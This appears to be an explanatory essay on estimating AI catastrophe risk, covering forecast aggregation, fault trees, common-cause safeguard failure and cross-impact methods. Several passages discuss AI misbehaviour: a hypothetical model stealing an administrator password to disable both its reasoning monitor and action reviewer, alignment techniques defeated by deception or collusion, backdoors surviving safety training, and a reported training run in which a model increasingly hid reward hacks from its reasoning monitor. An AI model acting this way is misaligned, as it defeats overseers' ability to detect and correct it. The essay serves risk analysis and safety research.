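The geometric mean also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. Bates had to change answers of 0 and 100 percent to 1 and 99 percent, because a probability of 100 percent has infinite odds and a single zero would make the whole average zero. When he dropped the highest and lowest 10 percent of answers to each question at a reader's request, his estimate rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent.

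One person's answers can change a combined estimate a lot. For the six reviewers of Carlsmith's report who answered every question, the geometric mean of odds for their products is 1 percent, but without Thorstad it is 8 percent. The arithmetic mean changes only from 14 to 17 percent. Mixing the reviewers' answers also matters, since averaging the six answers to each question and multiplying the averages gives only 6 percent.

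### The shape of the distribution

Bates cares more about the spread of the forecasts than about the 1.6 percent figure. His main conclusion is that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. He took that threshold from the contest's original sponsor, the Future Fund, which had said that an estimate that low would greatly change its plans.

Part of this still holds. A chain can't be more probable than its least likely step, so when people disagree widely about the steps, most products can fall well below the arithmetic mean, which a few very high ones pull up. Bates found a similar pattern using only the experts' answers, although fewer of the forecasts, about 35 to 40 percent, were then below 3 percent.

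The share of forecasts that are low still depends on how the inputs are sampled together. In the example with two inputs, three-quarters of the products are 9 percent or less if the computer samples the inputs separately, but only half are if the inputs move together. Positive correlation produces more high-risk forecasts, so Bates's "more likely than not" is less secure than the general shape of the distribution.

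The simulation also treats a spread of opinions as a spread of possible worlds, which is a large assumption. One person may answer 50 percent because the outcome depends on something nobody can predict. Another may answer 50 percent because they think alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1 percent risk, or very hard, with a 99 percent risk. The survey records the same answer for both. The simulation measures how much people disagree, which may be more or less than the uncertainty any of them should have.

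That difference matters for the advice Bates draws from the spread. He compares the situation to buying a house with a 10 percent risk of fire each year, then learning that the risk is 50 percent if a bad electrician named Smith did the wiring and about 1 percent if someone else did. The buyer should find out who did the wiring, because neither risk calls for the same response as 10 percent. This is good advice if there is a fact like Smith's involvement to discover. In the survey, answers about whether AI could disempower humanity contributed most to the gap between low and high forecasts, so Bates recommends more research on whether people could contain a hostile AI system, a recommendation that doesn't depend on the 1.6 percent.

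Bates calls his method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and says that fixing it would take a better statistician. With survey answers, a simple improvement is to pick one respondent at random for each sample and use all six of that person's answers, which keeps whatever connections that person saw between the steps. If the inputs are ranges, the computer can first draw a value for a common cause, such as the difficulty of alignment, and then draw each step's probability from a range that fits that value.

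## Several routes to catastrophe and several safeguards

Carlsmith's chain lists things that would all have to go wrong before a catastrophe. Soares thinks this is backwards, because ruin is the default and humanity avoids it only if many things go right. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022), he put the chance that misaligned AI causes ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive at more than 90 percent.

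### Many things that have to go right

In Soares's model, at least one leading organization needs a workable plan for using AI to prevent disaster and enough time to carry it out. Having enough time probably requires a lead of several years or unusually cautious competitors. Alignment researchers need to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they have to do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The organization must also tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs and keep its technology from leaking.

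Soares accepts that success at one of these tasks makes success at the others more likely, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Soares thinks the tasks are connected mainly through humanity's general competence. However many tasks there are, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that humanity is competent enough to handle them all. Someone who gives a 30 percent chance that governments and companies become competent about AI, and an 80 percent chance of survival if they do, should put survival at 24 percent or higher. Soares's 90 percent therefore depends less on the number of tasks than on a judgement that the world will handle AI about as badly as the US government handled COVID testing. Soares also concedes that some tasks can replace others, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

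A commenter, titotal, objected that the list leaves out the premise that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar, and pointed out that the last human win against the best Go program came only about a year after an AI first beat a professional player. But the premise still needs a probability. If it is 60 percent, the risk from early rogue AIs cannot exceed 60 percent, however many ways there are to end up with one.

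Eli Lifland, whose answers to Carlsmith's six questions multiply to 30 percent, had a related complaint about the chain. He thinks that people asked about a catastrophe picture one dangerous system, or one group of them, and forget how many developers there may be, instead of starting from a safe state. Players of strategy board games often think about which positions would make them likely to win, and the equivalent for AI would be a world in which nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a safe state is important, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as misuse and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that one can ask which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal.

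The risk depends on the number of developers, though not on how the question is framed. If each of 20 projects has a 5 percent chance of deploying a disastrous system, and the projects are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 64 percent. The projects probably aren't independent, because they use similar methods. If each has a 9 percent chance when alignment is hard and a 1 percent chance when it is easy, and the two cases are equally likely, the chance that at least one deploys a disastrous system falls to 52 percent, which is still about ten times the risk from a single project.

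### Adding up the routes

The total risk from several routes to catastrophe depends on how much they overlap. The table shows the probability that at least one of three equally likely routes leads to catastrophe.

| How the routes are related | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only one can happen | 15% | 90% |
| They are independent | 14.3% | 65.7% |
| They always happen together | 5% | 30% |

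When the routes are unlikely, treating them as independent or as mutually exclusive gives nearly the same estimate, because two of them would rarely happen together. Strong overlap makes a large difference in both columns. Some overlap is plausible for AI, since the routes share causes and one kind of harm can make another more likely.

Routes can also exclude one another because a forecaster counts only the first catastrophe. If a pandemic kills everyone in 2040, an AI takeover in 2045 is impossible. The probabilities of the routes then add up exactly to the total risk, but each one overstates how much preventing that catastrophe would reduce the total. Suppose three independent dangers would each have a 30 percent chance of striking if nothing else came first. The total risk is 65.7 percent, or 21.9 percent for each danger if all three are equally likely to come first. Eliminating one lowers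 the total only to 51 percent, a drop of 14.7 points, because in some futures one of the others would strike instead.

The 2023 essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, another entry in Open Philanthropy's contest, avoids counting overlaps twice by estimating a total and then splitting it into classes. For the total, it uses forecasts from the website Metaculus, whose users gave a 38 percent chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10 percent within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46 percent chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives 17 percent. Dividing by a 65 percent chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26 percent, which the essay uses as the chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. Dividing by 65 percent is correct only if every AI catastrophe before 2100 follows AGI that arrived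 by 2070. If some come from weaker systems or later AGI, 26 percent is too high.

The essay divides the 26 percent among 16 kinds of catastrophe, according to whether competition is intense, whether AI improves rapidly, whether one system dominates and whether the AI is aligned. Each probability is conditional on the earlier answers. For example, the probability of rapid improvement is 50 percent under intense competition and 30 percent under mild competition. The result is a 5.7 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control and a 6.0 percent chance of one from other causes, such as pandemics or nuclear wars that AI makes more likely. Adding them gives 11.7 percent, whereas treating them as independent would give 11.4 percent.

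The essay acknowledges that the clean division is an assumption. If a misaligned AI damaged public understanding so badly that a nuclear war followed, the model would count this only as loss of control. The case is not counted twice, but the class it is assigned to affects how the total risk is split between the two. The essay's main recommendation, that Open Philanthropy should pay more attention to dangers other than loss of control, depends on that split.

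### Fault trees

Fault trees can show alternative routes and necessary conditions in the same diagram. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an early one for AI. Its top event is a catastrophe in which a superintelligent AI takes control from humanity. This requires six conditions:

- AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself.
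- Somebody builds an AI that is capable of doing so.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

Some of the conditions can be met by several routes. For example, developers could build the self-improving AI from a new design or by emulating a whole human brain. Emulation requires three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the simulation.

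Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many were too uncertain, but the choice between AND and OR can matter as much as the numbers. They labeled two gates "AND/OR?" because they didn't know which was right. Their description of containment is also ambiguous. They write that it fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, then restate this so that both must fail. If each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, the chance of failure is 19 percent under the first reading and 1 percent under the second.

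An analyst who assigns probabilities to the conditions also has to consider how they depend on each other. Barrett and Baum note that building a self-improving AI earlier could make its progress slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out how to give it safe goals. Containment and safe goals would then tend to fail in different futures, so multiplying their marginal probabilities of failure would overstate the risk.

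A single event that appears in two branches has the opposite effect. Suppose a company has a monitor that reads an AI model's reasoning and a second AI that reviews the model's actions. Each misses a dangerous plan 5 percent of the time. There is also a 5 percent chance that the model obtains an administrator's password and turns both safeguards off. If all three events are independent, each safeguard fails 9.75 percent of the time, and multiplying those figures gives a 0.95 percent chance that both fail. The true chance is 5.2 percent, because the stolen password alone disables both safeguards.

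Engineers can avoid this mistake by finding the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes them as a way to identify the critical routes to failure. In this example, one minimal cut set is the stolen password and the other is a miss by both safeguards.

### Safeguards that fail together

Analysts often suspect that safeguards share a weakness without knowing what it is. For such cases, nuclear engineers use the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable all the safeguards at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of n safeguards fails with probability q, the probability that they all fail is approximately

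βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With three safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time and a β of 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Independent failures add 0.09³, or 0.07 percent. The chance that all three fail is therefore about 1.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if all failures are independent.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
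|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

After the third safeguard, adding more of the same kind barely lowers the risk. A fourth that shares their weakness lowers it from 1.07 to 1.01 percent. A fourth that fails independently of the others would lower it to 0.54 percent, even if it failed half the time.

The 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station involved a shared cause of this kind. When an earthquake cut off outside power, emergency diesel generators took over. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and left only one of its 13 generators working. Three reactors melted down. If the generators had failed independently, losing 12 of them would have been practically impossible, even if each had a one in ten chance of failure. The surviving generator, which helped keep reactors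 5 and 6 safe, was air-cooled, so it didn't need the seawater pumps that the wave had destroyed, and it stood on higher ground than most of the others.

Engineers can estimate β from records of equipment failures. Nobody has comparable records for safeguards against AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe, so researchers have to work out which conditions might defeat several safeguards at once.

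### Whether alignment techniques share weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to do this for seven alignment techniques. Drawing on published research, they listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail and judged which techniques each condition threatens:

- Cost: the technique is expensive or makes AI less useful, so developers don't use it.
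- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: AI systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people.
- Spread: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
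- Generalization: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | Capability, deception, spread, evaluation, generalization |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written principles | All except cost |
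| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | All except deception, though cost is uncertain |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalization |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion are uncertain |
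| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among AI helpers, and developers train a stronger AI on the results | Cost, generalization |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train AI, but the same five conditions could make all of them fail. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky. Poor generalization could make every technique fail except Scientist AI, which companies may avoid because it would probably produce less capable systems.

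Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both. But cost is different from the other conditions, because a second technique can't make the first one affordable, even though it may catch deception that the first one misses. If companies decide that debate costs too much, only representation engineering will be left to guard against deception, and deception is one of its weaknesses.

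Some of the table's judgements are uncertain. The table follows Dung and Mai's summary, which does not count deception or collusion as problems for iterated amplification, but their discussion warns that AI helpers working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory, and it covers only a sample of techniques and conditions.

Experiments provide some evidence that different techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a hidden "backdoor", which made it misbehave only when its instructions contained a particular trigger. Human feedback, further training on helpful and honest answers, and training against deliberately difficult inputs did not remove the backdoor, even in combination.

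Dung and Mai illustrate the stakes with two extreme cases, one in which techniques fail independently and one in which they always fail together. Real techniques probably fall between these, since a shared weakness makes joint failure more likely but not certain. For example, there might be a 10 percent chance that deception emerges early, and each of three techniques might fail 55 percent of the time if it does and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't. Each technique then has an overall failure rate of 10 percent, but all three fail together 1.7 percent of the time, 17 times as often as if they failed independently.

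This is also why Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favor a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. They left out methods for monitoring AI systems after training, which could provide a more independent layer of protection, although training can change how well monitoring works.

### When training weakens a monitor

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check this reasoning for signs of cheating. The check can become less useful if training acts directly on the reasoning as well as on the answers. Google estimated this effect by analyzing an existing training run.

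Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results on reward hacking from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words related to hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

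In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct training pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

An analyst might treat training and monitoring as two separate safeguards and multiply the chance that a model still cheats after training by the chance that a monitor misses it. If the monitor relied on the model to mention its hacks, it would have missed about 11 percent of them at the start of this run and 36 percent at the end. Using the 11 percent figure would make the product less than a third of its correct value. The chain rule requires the miss rate for models that still cheat after the training, which the analyst can't measure from the written reasoning alone. Google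 could measure the change in the miss rate because it also examined the solutions.

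## How cross-impact analysis works

A chain of multiplied probabilities can account for training that weakens a monitor, but only if the forecaster thinks of that effect and revises the right factor. Cross-impact analysis makes the search for such effects systematic, because the forecaster has to consider how each event on the list would affect every other. Turning these judgments into probabilities is harder than it looks, and the method's many variants differ mainly in how they do it.

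### From a card game to a computer program

Gordon and Helmer first used the idea in *Future*, a game that Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion in the mid-1960s. Each card described a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to find out whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the probabilities of other events. Players could also invest in events to make them more likely. Gordon points out that the best way to bring about a desired event might be to invest in a different one that would raise its probability.

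In 1968, Gordon and Hayward programmed a computer to play much the same game many times and count how often each event happened. According to Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, the program used a quadratic formula to update the probability P of one event when another happened. It amounts to this:

new P = P + s × P × (1 − P)

Here s runs from −1, if one event strongly discourages another, to +1, if it strongly encourages the other. It is closer to zero if the influencing event comes late in the period, because the event then has little time to take effect.

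Gordon and Hayward chose the formula mainly for convenience. It keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but it also sets an arbitrary limit on how much one event can raise the probability of another. An event with a probability of 20 percent can rise to 36 percent at most, however strong the other event's effect. Selwyn Enzer, another early developer of the method, switched to multiplying the odds, which removes this limit. Multiplying the odds by 20, for example, raises a probability of 20 percent to 83 percent.

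### Gordon's procedure

Gordon's 1994 description of the method also uses odds. Analysts begin by choosing the events, usually after reading the literature and interviewing experts. This step matters a great deal, because an influence that isn't on the list can't affect the result. Experts then estimate the probability of each event by some date, and say what that probability would become if each of the other events happened. Gordon's example has four unnamed events, three of which are enough to show the method:

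| If this event happens | Its initial probability | Event 1 becomes | Event 2 becomes | Event 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| Event 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.50 | – |

Event 2 raises the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.60. In odds, that is a rise from 0.33 to 1.5, so the computer multiplies the odds of event 1 by 4.5 whenever event 2 happens. It also needs a ratio for the plays in which event 2 doesn't happen. The experts don't have to supply this, because the futures with and without event 2 must average out to the initial probability of event 1:

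0.25 = 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × P(event 1 given not event 2)

The missing probability is about 0.017, so the failure of event 2 divides the odds of event 1 by about 20. With all the ratios in hand, the computer plays the game:

1. It picks an event at random.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's current probability, the event happens.
3. It multiplies the odds of the other events by the ratios for that outcome.
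4. It picks another event, and continues until it has decided them all.

Suppose the computer picks event 2 first and draws 0.31. Event 2 happens, so the probability of event 1 rises to 60 percent and that of event 3 falls from 75 to 60 percent. The computer then picks event 3 and draws 0.72, so event 3 doesn't happen. Because event 3 would have made event 1 much less likely, the probability of event 1 rises again, to 85 percent. One more draw decides event 1 and ends the play. After many plays, an event's final probability is the share of plays in which it happened.

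Analysts can then change one judgement and run the program again. If the results barely change, spending more time on that judgement has little value. To test a policy, they change the initial probabilities it would directly affect, or add the policy to the table as a new event, and compare the runs with and without it.

The table is useful even before anyone runs it. Enzer added up the sizes of the effects in each row to find the events that most influence the others, and in each column to find the events that are most affected. He also recorded how widely the experts disagreed about each effect.

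### What the initial probabilities mean

Gordon allows experts to judge the initial probabilities either in isolation or with all the other events in mind, and the two approaches require different arithmetic.

If the experts have the other events in mind, their answers have to pass a test. Suppose event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m has a probability of 0.60. Of 100 futures, n happens in 50 and m in 60, so both must happen in at least 10, and they can't both happen in more than 50. The probability of n given m is therefore at least 10/60, or 0.17, and at most 50/60, or 0.83. In general,

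(P(n) + P(m) − 1) / P(m) ≤ P(n given m) ≤ P(n) / P(m)

with 0 and 1 as the limits if either end falls outside them. These are the Fréchet bounds in another form. If an expert gives an answer outside the range, Gordon wants the expert to decide which judgement to change, and considers what people learn this way one of the method's main benefits.

The test can reject correct answers if the initial probabilities come from experts who judged the events in isolation. In the earlier example with 100 futures, AI systems that can outplan human experts (A) have a probability of 0.50 and raise the probability of a trillion dollars of damage (B) to 0.40. Judged in isolation, B has a probability of 0.10. The test caps the probability of B given A at 0.10/0.50, or 0.20, so it rejects the correct answer of 0.40. An analyst who ignored the test and calculated the probability of B if A does not occur would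 get −0.20, which is impossible.

The 1968 program, by contrast, left the other probabilities unchanged when an event failed to happen. If it decides A before B, starting B at its isolated value of 0.10 gives the right marginal probability for B, 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25. Starting B at the marginal probability of 0.25 gives 0.325, which is too high. An analyst therefore has to know whether the experts gave isolated or marginal probabilities before choosing the arithmetic.

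When experts judge each event in isolation, the final probabilities are new estimates that take the connections between events into account. The final probabilities should nearly match the initial ones if the experts had the whole set of events in mind, and Gordon attributes any gap to inconsistent judgements or to the combined effects of three or more events.

### Judgements that contradict one another

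All twelve conditional probabilities in Gordon's four-event example pass the range test, but if the initial probabilities are marginal, the probabilities for every pair of events are inconsistent. For example, the chain rule should give the same probability that events 1 and 2 both happen whichever event we start from. Starting from event 1, it gives 0.25 × 0.50, or 12.5 percent. Starting from event 2, it gives 0.40 × 0.60, or 24 percent.

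The simulation hides this conflict because each event still happens as often as the experts expected, 25 percent of the time for event 1 and 40 percent for event 2. With only these two events, the computer decides event 1 first in half of the plays and event 2 first in the other half. Both events therefore happen in 18.25 percent of plays, the average of 12.5 and 24 percent. As a result, event 2 happens in 73 percent of the plays in which event 1 happens, instead of the 50 percent that the experts gave.

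Random order can also weaken the effects that analysts want to measure. In another of Gordon's examples, about the chemical industry, more government intervention raises the probability of declining returns on conventional research from 20 to 40 percent. When Gordon made intervention certain and ran the program again, that probability rose only to 29 percent. This is likely because in about half of the plays the computer determined whether returns would decline before it reached intervention, and the average of 20 and 40 is 30. The other effects in that example also shrink by about half. The 1968 program avoided part of this problem by determining early whether an event occurred if it had to come before others.

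Some apparent contradictions may come from the wording of the question. Schindler cites Mitchell and Tydeman, who found that questions about conditional probability often confused people, who took them to mean "if A happens first, what is the chance that B follows?" Answers to that question for A then B and for B then A don't have to fit the chain rule, because they describe different sequences. Mitchell and Tydeman's solution was to ask explicitly about order and calculate ordinary conditional probabilities from the answers.

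Even a table with no contradictions doesn't show how combinations of events affect the probability of another event. The program therefore assumes that each event multiplies another's odds by the same ratio whatever else has happened, which can count the same evidence twice. Suppose events A and C always happen together because they have the same cause, and learning that either one has happened raises the probability of event B from 50 to 80 percent. C adds no evidence once we know A has happened, so B should stay at 80 percent. But the program multiplies the odds of B by four for A and by four again for C, which raises its probability to 94 percent.

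In the earlier example of a worldwide shutdown, any two of the three dangerous developments prevent the third, so the probability of all three is zero. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. Gordon's procedure gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12 percent, because the first development raises the probability of each of the others from 40 to 50 percent, and the second then raises the probability of the third to 60 percent. Including the dependence between pairs makes the error larger, even though every judgement in the table is correct.

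In his 1972 version of the method, Murray Turoff openly ignored such combinations, hoping their effects were small. He also let people adjust their answers on an interactive computer until the model behaved as they expected. That can catch mistakes in the answers, but it also makes people less likely to learn anything from the model that they didn't already believe.

### Dalkey and SMIC

Many of these problems arise because the program updates one event at a time. An alternative is to find a probability for every scenario, where a scenario specifies which events happen and which don't. Two events have four scenarios and ten events have 1,024. The scenario probabilities must add up to 1. Marginal and joint probabilities are then sums of scenario probabilities, and conditional probabilities are ratios of these sums, so they can't contradict one another.

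In 1972, Norman Dalkey replaced Gordon and Hayward's scale of influence with conditional probabilities. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, credit him with one of the first methods for calculating scenario probabilities from a consistent table of conditional probabilities. But experts seldom produce a consistent table, so someone has to decide how to handle the contradictions.

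Jean-Claude Duperrin and Michel Godet took up this problem while studying the future of nuclear power at the French Atomic Energy Commission. In *Prospective des systèmes* (1974), they complain that each formula for updating the probabilities gave a different result for the same example. In their own method, SMIC 74, experts estimate the probability of each event, both on its own and given that each other event does or doesn't happen. A computer then looks for the scenario probabilities that best fit these estimates, by minimizing the sum of the squared differences.

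Here is how that affects events 1 and 2 in Gordon's table. In SMIC, experts would estimate the probabilities that apply when an event doesn't happen, but here they come from Gordon's formula.

| Scenario | Probability implied by the answers | SMIC's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both events happen | 12.5% or 24% | 18.25% |
| Only event 1 happens | 1% | 1% |
| Only event 2 happens | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Neither happens | – | 53.25% |

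The result obeys the laws of probability, but it isn't what the experts believe. The probability of event 1 has fallen from 25 to 19 percent, and that of event 2 has risen from 40 to 46 percent. If event 1 happens, event 2 now has a 95 percent chance of happening, although the experts said 50 percent. It would be better to show the experts the contradiction and ask which answer they want to change.

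SMIC also has no unique best fit when there are four or more events, as Duperrin and Godet found. Four events have 16 possible scenarios, but the probabilities of the events and their six pairs provide only ten numbers, too few to determine the probabilities of all 16 scenarios. Very different probabilities for a disaster that requires all four events could therefore match the experts' answers equally well.

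Roponen and Salo developed a newer method that can also give every scenario a probability, even when some judgements conflict. Unlike a simulation, it gives the same result each time for the same judgements. It is also better suited to rare but severe outcomes, which a simulation can miss. A scenario with a probability of one in 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 random plays. Roponen and Salo used their method to study how 3D printing could affect the Finnish Defence Forces.

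### Cross-impact balance

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance, from 2006, uses scores instead of probabilities. Analysts describe the world with a few "descriptors", each of which can be in one of several states. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, for example, describes a model of global crises in which the states of global governance range from minimal engagement to "thick global governance". The analysts then score, usually from −3 to 3, how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every state of the other descriptors.

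This table has invented scores for three descriptors. Each row shows the influence of one state on the states along the top.

| | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress | High public concern | Low public concern | Strict regulation | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | | | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| Slow AI progress | | | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High public concern | 0 | 0 | | | 2 | −2 |
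| Low public concern | 0 | 0 | | | −2 | 2 |
| Strict regulation | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Light regulation | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | | |

To test a combination, we choose one state for each descriptor. Then, for every possible state, we add up the scores for the chosen states' influence on it. The combination is consistent if no descriptor has another state with a higher total than the chosen one.

One possible combination is fast progress, high concern and light regulation. Light regulation gives fast progress a score of 2 and slow progress −2, so fast progress passes. Fast progress gives high concern 2 and low concern −2, so high concern passes too. Light regulation gets 3 from fast progress, perhaps because companies are making a lot of money, and −2 from high concern, for a total of 1. Strict regulation gets −3 and 2, for a total of −1, so light regulation also passes and the combination is consistent.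 The other seven combinations fail, including slow progress with low concern and strict regulation, because a public that isn't worried favors light regulation.

The outcome can depend on a single score. If fast progress favored light regulation by only 1 to −1, strict regulation would outscore light regulation by 1 to −1 in a world with fast progress and high concern. Strict regulation favors slow progress, slow progress reduces concern, low concern favors light regulation, and light regulation brings back fast progress. None of the eight combinations would be consistent, because each one leads to another change.

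Testing combinations by hand quickly becomes impractical. The Cascade Institute's model has ten descriptors with three to five states each, so there are between 59,000 and 9.8 million combinations. The institute tests all of them with ScenarioWizard, free software from ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* in Stuttgart. Its *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) presents the method as a middle way that keeps experts' qualitative judgements while accounting for the strength of each influence.

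Roponen and Salo agree that such methods are easy to use and suit early exploration, but note that analysts can't combine them with probabilistic risk analysis. A consistent combination may be likely or unlikely, and an inconsistent one can still occur.

Salo and colleagues argue that the consistency rule is too strict for assessing risk. In an example from Weimer-Jehle's 2006 paper, four descriptors have three states each and one has four, but only three of the 324 combinations pass. Salo and colleagues also construct tables in which no combination passes. In one of these, the states are ordered from low to high and the scores rise or fall steadily with them, so the failure doesn't depend on erratic judgements.

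Ignoring the inconsistent combinations can make a risk look much too small. The total risk is the probability of each combination times the chance of catastrophe in it, added up over all combinations. Suppose the consistent combinations have a total probability of 60 percent and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, while the inconsistent ones have a total probability of 40 percent and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 4.6 percent, but someone who looked only at the consistent combinations would put it at 1 percent.

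This is a serious problem for estimates of AI risk, because a catastrophe can happen in an unstable world. In the example that never settles down, one could happen during a brief period of fast progress and light regulation. Salo and colleagues accept that analysts can reduce the problem by deliberately adding risky combinations, but the method gives analysts no way to tell whether they have added enough. The narrow selection may be an advantage for planners who want a few plausible futures to discuss.

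### Bounds instead of a single answer

Salo and colleagues propose keeping every scenario and treating each judgement as a constraint on the scenario probabilities. An expert can say that an event has a probability between 20 and 30 percent, or that one event makes another two to three times as likely. A computer then finds the lowest and highest risk among all the sets of scenario probabilities that satisfy these constraints.

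In the shutdown example, each development has a probability of 40 percent and each pair happens together 20 percent of the time. If these are the only constraints, the probability that all three happen can be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. Gordon's procedure gives 12 percent and does not show that the experts' answers allow this whole range. An expert who knows about the shutdown can add a constraint on all three developments together, which narrows the range to exactly 0 percent.

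The same calculation can prevent contradictions while the experts are still answering. Before each question, the computer works out the lowest and highest answers that fit the earlier ones. In Gordon's table, once the experts have given events 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.25 and 0.40, and event 2 a probability of 0.50 if event 1 happens, the probability of event 1 given event 2 has to be 0.3125. The computer would flag the answer of 0.60 immediately, while the experts still remember their reasons. Salo and colleagues recommend checking answers as they are given because it is hard to work out afterwards which of many conflicting statements is most wrong.

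Their nuclear waste example has 1,152 scenarios, each with its own chance that radiation will exceed the safety threshold. The inputs are ranges. For example, a major earthquake has a probability of 0.50 to 0.88 percent and would make rapid decay of the barriers 1.6 to 7.0 times as likely. Information about directly linked factors barely lowers the maximum risk, because the six factors at the start of the causal paths can still combine in the most dangerous way. The maximum risk drops substantially only when Salo and colleagues require each pair of these six to be almost independent, so that the outcome of one changes the probability of another by no more than 0.5 percent.

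A regulator can compare the range with the highest risk it would tolerate. The system is safe enough if the whole range is below that level, and too risky if the whole range is above it. If the level lies inside the range, the analysts need more information. For AI, the range will often be wide, but it would show which conclusions the experts' judgements support and which depend on an unstated assumption.

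The method requires an estimate of the harm in every scenario. A computer model could supply these estimates for the waste repository, but experts would have to guess them for AI. If the estimates are too low, or the experts' ranges are too narrow, the true risk can lie outside the bounds.

### Cost and accuracy

Filling in a full table for n events takes n² − n judgements about influence, or 1,560 for 40 events. At one minute each, these would take 26 hours. Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." Salo and colleagues' ratio is the same in both directions, so it needs only half as many judgements, but 780 would still take 13 hours.

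Accounting for combinations of events adds many more questions. Asking how each pair of events would affect every other event takes another 360 questions for ten events and 29,640 for 40. Duperrin and Godet calculate that a complete description of ten events, with a probability for each one under every combination of the other nine, would take 5,120 numbers. If the order of events also mattered, it would take about 10 million. Analysts therefore have to choose a few combinations that seem important, such as two developments that would together provoke a shutdown.

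AI could make the judgements much less work to collect. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses an AI model to play a panel of experts who agree on the descriptors, their states and the influences between them. A probabilistic version of cross-impact balance then generates scenarios for paths toward net-zero emissions. But if one model plays every expert, they may all make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

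Cross-impact analysis assumes that conditional probabilities are, at least in some applications, more accurate than direct estimates of the same events. Gordon acknowledged in 1994 that this assumption was "unproved". To fill in each cell of the table, an expert has to suppose that an event has happened. The Princeton students who only supposed an election result changed their estimates much less than those who saw it. If experts do the same, the effects in their tables will be too weak.

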